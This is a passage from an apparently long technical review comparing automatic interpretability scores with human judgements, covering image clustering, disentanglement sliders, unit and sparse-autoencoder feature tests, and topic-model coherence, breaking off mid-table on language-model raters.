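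Johnson and colleagues then collected new photographs that matched each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Participants identified real weaknesses more often from the clusters than from a random sample of errors. But the number of photographs in a cluster that fitted a description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. Someone might see 18 snowy streets among a cluster's 20 photographs and blame the snow, when the detector fails on small, distant objects. With only 15 participants, the study could have missed a weak association. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a description that fits the images explains why the model grouped them.

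A study of brain recordings gives a more extreme example of image groups that are coherent but hard to name. Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, took one person's brain responses to thousands of photographs and extracted the main dimensions along which they varied. They asked 154 other people to compare photographs from one end of a dimension with a random group and choose the group whose images were more alike. Accuracy was significantly above chance for 18 of 40 dimensions. One of the 18 produced a mixture of categories with no apparent organising principle. The dimensions came from a brain rather than a trained model, but the result suggests that a label set of any length could miss groupings that people can perceive.

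### Agreement between the two models

If SeLa and MoCo often find concepts that ImageNet lacks, their clusters might resemble each other more than they resemble ImageNet's labels. Laina and colleagues found an adjusted mutual information (AMI) of 44.0% between the two clusterings, 40.7% between SeLa and ImageNet, and 37.3% between MoCo and ImageNet.

Part of this could come from SeLa and MoCo both having 3,000 clusters. But when MoCo had 1,000 clusters, AMI was higher between the models (46.4) than between MoCo and ImageNet (39.5). The adjusted Rand index (ARI) results are less clear. When both models had 3,000 clusters, ARI was higher between them (9.3) than between ImageNet and either SeLa (8.3) or MoCo (5.3). When MoCo had 1,000, SeLa's ARI was lower with MoCo (6.8) than with ImageNet (8.3).

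The models' agreement alone does not show that their clusters are meaningful. Both are ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs, so both could easily group images by a property that people find useless, such as blur. How reliably people recognised clusters of intermediate purity is stronger evidence. Laina and colleagues also show several pairs of matching clusters, one from each model, with similar purity and an obvious common theme, but they chose these pairs as interesting examples.

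### Cluster size, sampling and age

Reviewers of the 2020 paper asked whether small clusters might be easier to recognise, which would make comparisons between models unfair. The researchers replied that SeLa's clusters are almost equal in size, with 418 to 435 photographs each, whereas MoCo's range from 1 to 1,238. They had therefore tested only MoCo clusters with at least 200 photographs, whose mean size was 465. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results do not apply to MoCo's smallest clusters. It also remains unclear how size affects coherence, because SeLa's clusters hardly vary in size and the published figures for MoCo combine all sizes.

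Choosing ten clusters from every band suits the study of purity, but it is a poor way to rank models. Even if most of a model's clusters were in the lowest band, its average over the seven bands would still look excellent. Scoring the whole model would require either sampling clusters at random or weighting each band by the number of clusters it contains.

The models are also old. In the later reverse-probing results, DINO with a vision transformer scored far above MoCo-v1. Newer models may produce fewer clusters in the lowest band, where purity was most informative. Purity would then be even less useful for predicting which clusters people can recognise.

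### Right answers for other reasons

A correct choice does not show which concept the participant had in mind. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people had to find the intruder among five images, choose an image that belonged to a group, and name what a group had in common. In its example of an intruder question, the correct image is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A participant who picks it for its coat colour gets the same credit as one who picks it for its species. The naming task helps to distinguish these two reasons.

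People can also choose the correct image by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested this on an earlier kind of experiment, in which participants see images that activate part of a network strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, accuracy was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing, because participants could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong image.

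The difference in baselines reversed a ranking. In the original experiment the ResNet scored higher, at 83% against the transformer's 80%, but the transformer was further above its own baseline. Laina and colleagues showed no examples from outside the cluster, which removes this clue. Even so, anyone comparing two models by a few points of coherence should first repeat the test with ten unrelated reference photographs to measure each model's baseline.

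### Memes and tissue slides

Label-based scores and human judgments agreed more closely in a test on internet memes. *Clustering Internet Memes Through Template Matching and Multi-Dimensional Similarity* (Bloem and Ilievski, 2025) compares ways of clustering 20,786 memes by features such as image content, text and faces. Its label-based score, consistency, is majority purity against the entries of KnowYourMeme, an online encyclopedia of memes. In the human test, 12 people saw four memes from one cluster and one from another and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

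| Method | Memes clustered | Consistency | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 5,000 | 0.94 | 93.1–98.5% |
| Template-based, all features | 11,000 | 0.87 | 86.5% |
| Template-based, local features | 5,000 | 0.84 | 86.5% |
| Template-based, local features | 11,000 | 0.79 | 68.0% |
| Standard, all features | 11,000 | 0.54 | 49.1% |

Local features describe faces and small regions of the image. The standard method clusters all the memes at once, while the template-based method first clusters the 5,000 most similar memes and then adds each of the others to its nearest cluster.

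As consistency falls, human accuracy falls or stays the same. One likely reason is that KnowYourMeme's entries are close to the groups people have in mind when they look at memes, whereas ImageNet's labels split dogs into breeds and omit babies. But the table has only five rows from closely related methods. Bloem and Ilievski also computed consistency on the KnowYourMeme images alone, while the human test included memes from Reddit as well.

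They also asked people directly whether the memes in a cluster were related. People often said no when the clusters were based on visual form, for instance when screenshots had been grouped because they shared the same repost button. People rarely considered memes with the same colour palette related unless the memes had something else in common.

Such yes-or-no questions need a comparison group. In *Meme Similarity and Emotion Detection using Multimodal Analysis*, Konyspay, Shamoi and colleagues (2025) grouped memes with CLIP and reported that 50 participants agreed with the model 67% of the time. If the participants saw only groups that the model had rated as similar, someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 100% agreement. A forced choice avoids this problem.

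Specialists can recognise clusters that mean little to most people. In *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns for therapeutic strategies*, Liu, Polack and colleagues (2025) trained a model without labels on small patches of microscope slides from colon tumours and divided the patches into 47 clusters. A medical researcher then saw three rows of five patches, two rows from one cluster and one from another, and had to find the odd row. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Over 50 questions per cluster, she was always right for 17 clusters and right 84–98% of the time for the other 30. Results were similar on slides from a separate clinical trial, which were not used to train the model.

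These figures are impressive, but they come from a single assessor who had also helped to describe the clusters. Liu and colleagues had removed 12 preliminary clusters made up mainly of artefacts or out-of-focus patches, the kind of material that filled many of the low-purity clusters in the ImageNet experiment. They chose the number of clusters partly by silhouette but did not repeat the human test with other numbers, so the results cannot show whether choosing by silhouette gave the most recognisable clusters.

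The odd row also came from a random cluster, so the test is similar to one with random negatives. The 47 clusters form eight larger families, such as muscle or tumour tissue, and most mistakes involved clusters that were close to each other or in the same family. If the families were equal in size, the odd row would come from the same family in only about 11% of questions. An assessor who guessed on those questions and made no other mistakes would still be right about 93% of the time.

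## Human tests of single dimensions and features

People can recognise a cluster of photographs without knowing what any single dimension of the vectors represents. The mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI should predict how well people understand individual dimensions. Researchers have tested this understanding by having people control latents, predict when or where a feature is active, or describe a feature in words. These tasks don't always rank models the same way.

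### Moving sliders towards a target

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked participants to try to match a generated image to a target image shown beside it by adjusting the model's latents. Each latent had its own slider, and the model redrew the image immediately when a participant moved one. Participants aimed for 90% agreement between the two images and could skip to the next target after trying for 30 seconds. A perfect match was always possible because the same model had generated the target from another set of latent values.

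Two of the datasets had known factors. One was dSprites, the collection of simple shapes, and the other was Sinelines, a set of curves that are each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. The factors in Sinelines are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

For each dataset, Ross and colleagues compared three models with five latents each. In the "ground truth" model, the latents were the factors themselves. The second was a variational autoencoder (VAE). The third was an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the VAE's regularisation and usually mixes the factors. Fifteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk per dataset tried five targets with each model. The table gives the share of targets they matched, the difficulty they reported from 1 to 7, and the squared error added up over the time they spent, in thousands:

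| Dataset and model | MIG | DCI | Completed | Difficulty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.09 | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.15 | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 | 59.6 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 52.0 |

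On both datasets, completion and difficulty rank the three models in the same order as MIG and DCI. This is direct evidence that disentanglement scores track something people can use, but the test was easy because Ross and colleagues had picked the autoencoder and the ground truth model expecting the first to be confusing and the second clear. Only the VAEs were intermediate cases. Their completion rates differed from those of the other models by 20 to 36 percentage points, but the differences were only marginally significant.

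Differences in MIG match differences in human performance less well. On dSprites, the VAE's MIG of 0.09 would look like failure in most papers and is only 0.06 higher than the autoencoder's, yet people matched more than three times as many targets with the VAE. From the VAE to the ground truth model, MIG rises by 0.91 but completion by only 24 percentage points.

The two VAEs also have the same DCI, although people found the dSprites VAE much harder. The datasets seem about equally difficult, since the ground truth models got similar ratings. In a pilot study where participants thought aloud, one person was confused that two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally. Someone using the Sinelines VAE quickly found one slider for slope and another for height, and struggled only with the wave.

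Ranking the models by error gives a different order on dSprites, where error was slightly higher for the VAE than for the autoencoder. The difference was small compared with the variation between participants.

A high completion rate might also mean that a model can produce only a few different images, so random movements soon match the target. Ross and colleagues argue against this explanation by noting that people did best with the ground truth model for Sinelines, the only one of the three that can reproduce every curve in the dataset exactly. But the task does not always require understanding. People who could not make sense of the sliders moved them one at a time and watched whether the agreement percentage rose. One participant said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it.

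### Guessing the value of one latent

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a simpler one modelled on earlier interpretability studies. Participants saw one generated image, along with a separate panel of examples of each level, and had to say whether a particular latent was low, medium or high. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

On dSprites, people were right 75% of the time with the ground truth model and 61% with the autoencoder. On Sinelines, they were right 65% of the time with the ground truth model and 81% with the autoencoder, even though hardly anyone could explain the autoencoder's latents. The Sinelines difference had a p-value of 0.003, which does not meet the threshold of 0.00011 that Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 statistical tests. Still, people should not have done better with the autoencoder on a task meant to detect an obvious difference.

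The participants' comments suggest why it did. Many of them chose the level whose examples looked most like the image, without trying to work out what the latent meant. This worked well for the autoencoder because its examples of "high" and "low" showed little variety. Some questions about the ground truth model were nearly impossible. A phase near 0 and a phase near 2π produce almost the same curve, so even someone who understood phase perfectly could not tell "low" from "high". A change in frequency is also invisible when the wave is almost flat.

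The layout of the examples also affected the results. In another version, each row of images showed the latent's value increasing from left to right. People answered questions about a shape's vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with its horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row. Both positions are equally simple factors, with a perfect MIG. A score from this task therefore depends on the display as well as the model.

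### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, does not list the factors that produced each image, which MIG and DCI require. Ross and colleagues could therefore use only the human measures. They tested five models with five latents each, using 15 new participants per model and seven targets per person, and lowered the required agreement to 75%.

| Model | Completed | Difficulty | Error |
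|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |

InfoGAN and β-TCVAE are meant to learn disentangled latents. Chen, Li and colleagues proposed β-TCVAE in the same 2018 paper as MIG, and it trains the latents to be statistically independent. The version in the last row also learned from digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit.

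Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models more interpretable on real data. The evidence is strongest for the model that used labels, and encouraging but inconclusive for the models trained without them. Among the latter, the plain VAE was no better than the autoencoder, although it was clearly better on both synthetic datasets. β-TCVAE did better, but a t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.01, far above the study's significance threshold.

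The study probably overstated how well people did with the worst models. Ross and colleagues excluded participants who matched no targets, partly because some had overlooked the control for choosing a digit. With ten latents, this left 88% of participants for the labelled model but 42% for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's published completion rate of 35% would fall to about 15% if everyone excluded were counted as scoring zero. The labelled model's completion rate stayed near 71% when the number of latents increased from five to ten, but its reported difficulty rose from 3.4 to 4.4.

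Despite its success, the slider task has a limited range of use. In a think-aloud study with MNIST, eight of ten participants complained that the agreement percentage did not match how similar the digits looked to them. A model with hundreds of latents would also need hundreds of sliders. The problem with DINOv3 is more basic, because the sliders need images generated from vectors and DINOv3 only computes vectors from images.

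### Predicting what activates a unit

For models that cannot generate images, researchers can show people what activates part of the network and test whether those people can predict its response to a new input. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* for units of nine networks, most of them trained with labels. A unit here is a single neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer, which applies the same filter across the image.

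Participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images as examples and chose between two new images, as in the task described earlier. The experiment covered 767 units, with about 30 people for each, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

With photographs as examples, people were right around 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time, and newer designs such as ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but the better classifiers were no easier to predict.

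Many researchers illustrate units with synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts until they activate the unit as strongly as possible. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network on which Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two, even though a synthetic image in principle isolates the feature. A photograph that activates a feather detector usually shows a whole bird, so the viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky.

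The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were among the most extreme in the whole dataset, which made the choice as easy as possible. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with images from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation, which are still unusual. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Units that were easy in the first test were not necessarily easy in the harder one, so even the ranking of units depends on how the researcher picks the images. Hard negatives had a similar effect on how well people recognized clusters.

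### A similarity measure in place of participants

Testing 767 units cost more than $12,000, and a large network has many thousands. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new image q to a set of examples E. The preference of q for the strong examples is

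Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

where E⁺ holds the strongly activating examples and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating new images, and σ turns any number into a probability. If q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, its preference is 0.3. If q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.4, its preference is −0.05. The difference is positive, so the method favours the right answer. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such choices. The researchers set the one adjustable number, α, using 5% of the units from the human experiment.

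The scores agreed closely with people's answers. The correlation was 0.98 across the experimental conditions for the nine networks and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimate that no method could have exceeded 0.82 for single units, because 30 answers per unit leave some noise in the human scores.

They also used the MIS to make predictions before collecting any answers. For two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between. Their performance had a correlation of 0.85 with the MIS, although choosing units from the extremes tends to raise a correlation.

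Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. In this comparison, better ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored barely above chance.

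The MIS also changed unexpectedly during training. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data and then fell as the network became more accurate, so a high MIS may mean that a network has learned very little. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

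The MIS closely matches human answers, which supports using it as a substitute for this task, but it can also share the task's faults. The control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that participants can rule out the wrong image from the weak examples alone. The MIS formula also uses those examples, so it can give a unit a high score for the same reason.

### Finding a feature in a photograph

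In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants see one new photograph and click where they expect a feature to appear, instead of choosing between two images. The features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. For most models, the SAE had 7,680 features, of which 38 could be active at once for any image patch.

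For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers took the three features of each model that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction, which gave 1,677 trials per model. As a guide, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and heatmaps that marked where the feature was active in those photographs.

A heatmap of the new photograph determines the score of a click. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower activation than the clicked point, and m the share of pixels below the average activation. A click above the average scores

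0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m).

If 60% of pixels lie below the average and the clicked point exceeds 90% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3/0.4, or about 0.88. A similar formula gives clicks below the average a score between 0 and 0.5.

The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average only 0.45 in this example, and even less for a feature confined to a small spot. Someone who always clicked the main object might score above 0.5 without understanding anything about the feature, so different models' scores may still have somewhat different baselines.

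The table gives the median click scores in per cent. The second column of scores uses the same clicks but a different method of making heatmaps. All the models except ViT-S are about the same size.

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Other heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 |
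| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 |

The four foundation models, which learned from very large datasets without class labels, all scored below ViT-B, which is surprising because they are newer and mostly better classifiers. But ViT-S was level with CLIP and DINOv3 on the first set of heatmaps and behind them on the second, where ViT-B led DINOv3 by only 1.4 points. The evidence that training with labels produces more interpretable features therefore comes from only one model, and the size of its advantage depends on the heatmaps. The choice of features also favored ViT-B, which had trained on the ImageNet classes that the linear classifier was predicting.

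The features also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. When the researchers trained a second SAE for each model with a different seed, only about half of the original features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close counterpart. Leaving out the features without one changed the scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored highest. The average scores therefore seem fairly robust, even though many individual features did not recur in the second SAE.

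### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, examined whether alignment with human similarity judgments helps explain why some models' features are easier to find than others'. In the underlying experiments, people saw three images and picked the one least like the others. The fine-grained version used images that differed in visual details, and the coarse version used images of different kinds of objects. A model's alignment is how often the distances between its vectors for the images lead to the same choice.

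| Model | Click score | Fine-grained alignment | Coarse alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

Coarse alignment correlated strongly with the click scores (r = 0.84, p = 0.04), but fine-grained alignment did not predict them (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability depends more on whether a model's broad categories match people's than on how well it captures visual detail.

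Six models are very few for such a conclusion. The correlation comes mostly from ViT-B, which is high on both measures, and from SigLIP and DINOv2, which are low on both. CLIP and DINOv3 have almost the same click score despite a gap of more than 7 points in coarse alignment. The rank correlation is lower, at 0.77, and is not significant with six models. On a second set of coarse judgements, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a correlation of 0.71, which isn't significant either.

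An experiment with a single model complicates the finding about fine detail. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on fine-grained human judgements. The further-trained version had higher fine-grained alignment (95.5%, compared with 86.8% for the original) and a higher click score (86.8, compared with 71.2), but its ImageNet accuracy was 7 points lower.

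The two results can both be right. The six models' fine-grained alignment varies by only about 4 points, which may be too little to show an effect. The features also became more localised with the further training, which may have helped independently of alignment. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the best predictor of a model's click score was how concentrated a feature's activity was in a small part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91. For single units, however, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated the activity was and how well people predicted it. Localised features may help only in a task about location, or the relation may hold between models but not between the units of one network.

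### Putting a feature into words

People's written descriptions of features help test the first of these explanations, because they don't depend on clicking the right spot. In the same study, participants saw the same guides to a feature and wrote a short description of it. The study then used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were.

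ViT-B was again ahead of all four foundation models on both measures. The fit of the descriptions correlated at 0.84 with the click scores and at 0.99 with how localised the features were. So the advantage of localised features extends beyond clicking, at least in comparisons between whole models. CLIP was both a judge and one of the models under test, but the results were similar with six other judges.

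People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they understood a feature, so asking them is no substitute for testing them. They were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, although their descriptions agreed least for that model and it had the lowest click score.

Ross and colleagues also let people name the sliders for MNIST. For the labelled model with five latents, everyone who named the digit control called it something like "number" or "digit", and most found a slider for rotation or slant. For β-TCVAE, the names included "thickness" but also "0-1" and "3-5-6", which suggests those sliders mixed the digit with its style. Only about one person in five could name any given slider of the autoencoder.

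People can understand a dimension without having a name for it. One participant could tell what some of the β-TCVAE sliders were doing and use them, but knew of no agreed word for their effects.

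## Human tests of topics and document clusters

A topic model supplies words for every dimension it learns, whereas people often struggle to name a slider or a visual feature. The model finds K topics in a collection of unlabelled documents, and each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary. A document's latent vector lists the proportions of the K topics in it, which add up to 1. With K = 50, an article about a museum's budget might get 0.6 for one topic, 0.3 for another and almost nothing for the rest. People usually interpret a topic from its five to ten most probable words, such as "artist", "gallery" and "painting".

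Topics are easy to show to people as lists of words, and researchers have compared human judgements of them with automatic scores for more than 15 years. The main automatic score seemed well founded until newer models began to score higher than the models researchers had used to validate it.

### Finding the intruder

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by predictive likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the words of unseen documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether models with a higher likelihood also have latent spaces that people find more meaningful. They trained three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is the best known of the three. The correlated topic model (CTM) also learns which topics tend to occur together,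 and pLSI is an older method that makes no assumption about how documents mix topics.

In the word intrusion task, a participant sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so participants cannot identify it merely because it is rare. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the other five words have nothing in common, participants can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. The score is the share of participants who find the intruder.

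The topic intrusion task tests the documents' vectors. The participant reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the document's strongest topics, and the participant has to find the fourth, a random weak one. Each answer scores

log θ(intruder) − log θ(choice),

where θ is the proportion of a topic in the document. If the intruder has a proportion of 0.01 and the participant picks a topic with 0.2, the answer scores ln(0.01/0.2), or about −3.0. A correct answer scores 0, the maximum. LDA scored well on the article "Lindy Hop", which has one clear subject, and badly on "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

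CTM had the best likelihood in three of the six comparisons, more than either of the other models, but did worst on both human tasks. Across all the models, better likelihood tended to go with lower human scores. The test itself may explain part of CTM's poor result. Chang and colleagues point out that CTM's topics are correlated, so a random intruder may come from a closely related topic. Such an intruder would be hard to spot for the same reason as a hard negative from a neighbouring image cluster. This explanation fits pLSI less well, but giving pLSI more topics also improved its likelihood and made its intruders harder to find.

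### Counting how often words meet

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate from a topic's words. The one that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which rewards words that often occur together in a reference collection of documents. For two words v and w,

NPMI(v, w) = log[P(v, w) / (P(v) · P(w))] / −log P(v, w),

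where P(v) is the share of documents that contain v, and P(v, w) is the share that contain both words.

If two words each occur in 1% of documents and occur together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as the 0.01% expected by chance. Their normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is ln 50, or 3.91, divided by −ln 0.005, or 5.30, which is about 0.74. NPMI is 1 for words that always occur together, 0 for independent words and −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for ten words. Researchers usually count how often words occur together within a sliding window of ten words instead of a whole document.

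The numerator alone is pointwise mutual information (PMI). Averaging PMI over the four combinations of each word being present or absent gives the ordinary mutual information between the two words. Coherence uses only the case where both are present.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, added the denominator in NPMI because plain PMI favours rare words. People in their tests gave the top rating to both "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and "city, county, district, population, town". On a scale from 0 to 1, PMI was 0.61 for the first topic and 0.34 for the second, while NPMI was 0.59 and 0.52.

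The denominator in NPMI only partly removes the preference for rare words. If two equally common words each appear in half of the documents containing the other, their NPMI is 0.54 when each occurs in 10% of all documents, 0.74 at 1%, and 0.89 at 0.001%.

### The evidence that made NPMI standard

Lau and colleagues reused the topics from the 2009 study and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate each one from 1 to 3, collecting about eight ratings per topic. They then compared NPMI with the average rating, using a large reference collection from the same source as the topics:

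| Correlation with average human ratings | Wikipedia | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI, averaged over each model's topics | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| NPMI, single topics | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| One person against the others, single topics | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The correlations in the first row are almost perfect, but they come from only nine models per collection. Three of the nine were CTMs, and one group of clearly worse models can produce a high correlation by itself. The other rows are stronger evidence because they use about 900 topics per collection. For single topics, NPMI predicted the average rating at least as well as one more human rater would have.

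The two human measures agreed less well with each other, with a correlation between ratings and intrusion scores of about 0.9 across models but only about 0.65 across single topics. One odd word can mislead people in the intrusion task without spoiling the topic. People rated a topic about business highly, but only a quarter found its intruder, because the others chose "loch", which had strayed into the topic's word list. Conversely, everyone found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", although people rated the topic close to the bottom of the scale. Finding an intruder requires only that one word differ from the others, even if the others form no recognisable group.

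### Newer models with higher scores

Neural topic models, which learn topics by training a neural network, soon reached higher NPMI scores than LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced such models and claimed better coherence. None had tested this claim with people. Of the 36 that computed a coherence score, only 10 explicitly named the reference collection.

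Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. For each kind of model they tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI. At least 15 people rated each of the resulting 300 topics, and at least 15 did the word intrusion task for each topic.

D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI scores, and LDA was a clear second. On Wikipedia, for example, the average over each topic's top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. The human results were much closer, with D-VAE doing better in the intrusion task and LDA getting better ratings. Average ratings for all the models were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3, and people found 70–80% of the intruders.

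For single topics, coherence still agreed with human judgments to some extent. NPMI's rank correlation with both human measures was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the reference collection. To test whether this was enough to choose between models, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from a collection's pool of 150 and treated them as the output of two models. In 31–48% of the cases where NPMI differed significantly between the sets, the human scores showed no matching difference. Even the best automatic score produced such false positives about a fifth of the time. NPMI also missed many differences that people perceived.

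A model with a higher NPMI than LDA therefore does not necessarily produce topics that people find clearer. The result also weakens the case for applying coherence to new kinds of data, as Chen and colleagues did when they scored topics made of genes.

### Why the scores and the readers disagree

Some of the topics with the largest disagreements show what NPMI rewards and what it misses:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Human rating, 1–3 | Intruder found |
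|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, kitchen | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports. They constantly appear together, but few people know them. In the two tasks, people said they were familiar with the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM but only about 70% for D-VAE. Topics with higher coherence were also less familiar on average, which fits how NPMI scores rare words. Most people still found the intruder among the abbreviations, perhaps because it was the only ordinary word. This may partly explain why D-VAE did better at intrusion than in the ratings.

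Unfamiliar words only partly explain the mismatch between automatic and human scores. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

Another cause is the reference text. The second and third topics come from property listings and obituaries in the New York Times. Their words are typical of those pages, so the topics score well when the newspaper is the reference, although "taxes" and "bedroom" have no obvious connection for someone who doesn't know the source. The last two topics show the opposite error, a low score for words that any reader can see are related. Words such as "mayor" and "governor" may rarely occur within ten words of each other.

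Choosing a better reference corpus is difficult. Lau and colleagues had generally found that scores matched people's ratings of whole models most closely when the reference corpus came from the same source as the topics. In the 2021 experiments, Wikipedia tended to work best, even for topics from the newspaper. The best window, reference corpus and number of words may all depend on the dataset, so NPMI scores from papers that make different choices are not comparable.

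Hoyle and colleagues also question whether a score validated on older models applies to newer ones. Neural models can reach NPMI values above the range in the 2014 study, and the relation found there may not hold at those values. Some neural models also use word vectors, which other researchers have shown to encode PMI, so these models might produce high-scoring topics without describing the documents well. The word-vector explanation does not fit the 2021 results very well, since ETM uses word vectors but had the lowest NPMI of the three models. Choosing every model's settings by NPMI may have mattered more, because it favours settings that score well because of flaws in NPMI.

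A reader's background also affects how they interpret a topic. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) includes a response from a participant from India about a topic on competitions in language processing. ChatGPT had picked "hindi" as the intruder, but the participant knew that Hindi and Tamil belonged there, so no single coherence score could match both readings of the list.

### Asking a language model to rate topics

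A language model captures far more about the meanings of words than a table of counts does, so researchers have tried using one in place of human raters, as others have for neural network features. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 300 topics from the 2021 study, with instructions similar to those for people. The table gives the rank correlations with human scores across both collections, and its last column shows how well groups of people agreed with each other. C_v, another coherence score, compares words by their wider patterns of co-occurrence.

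| Task | NPMI | C_v | ChatGPT | People |
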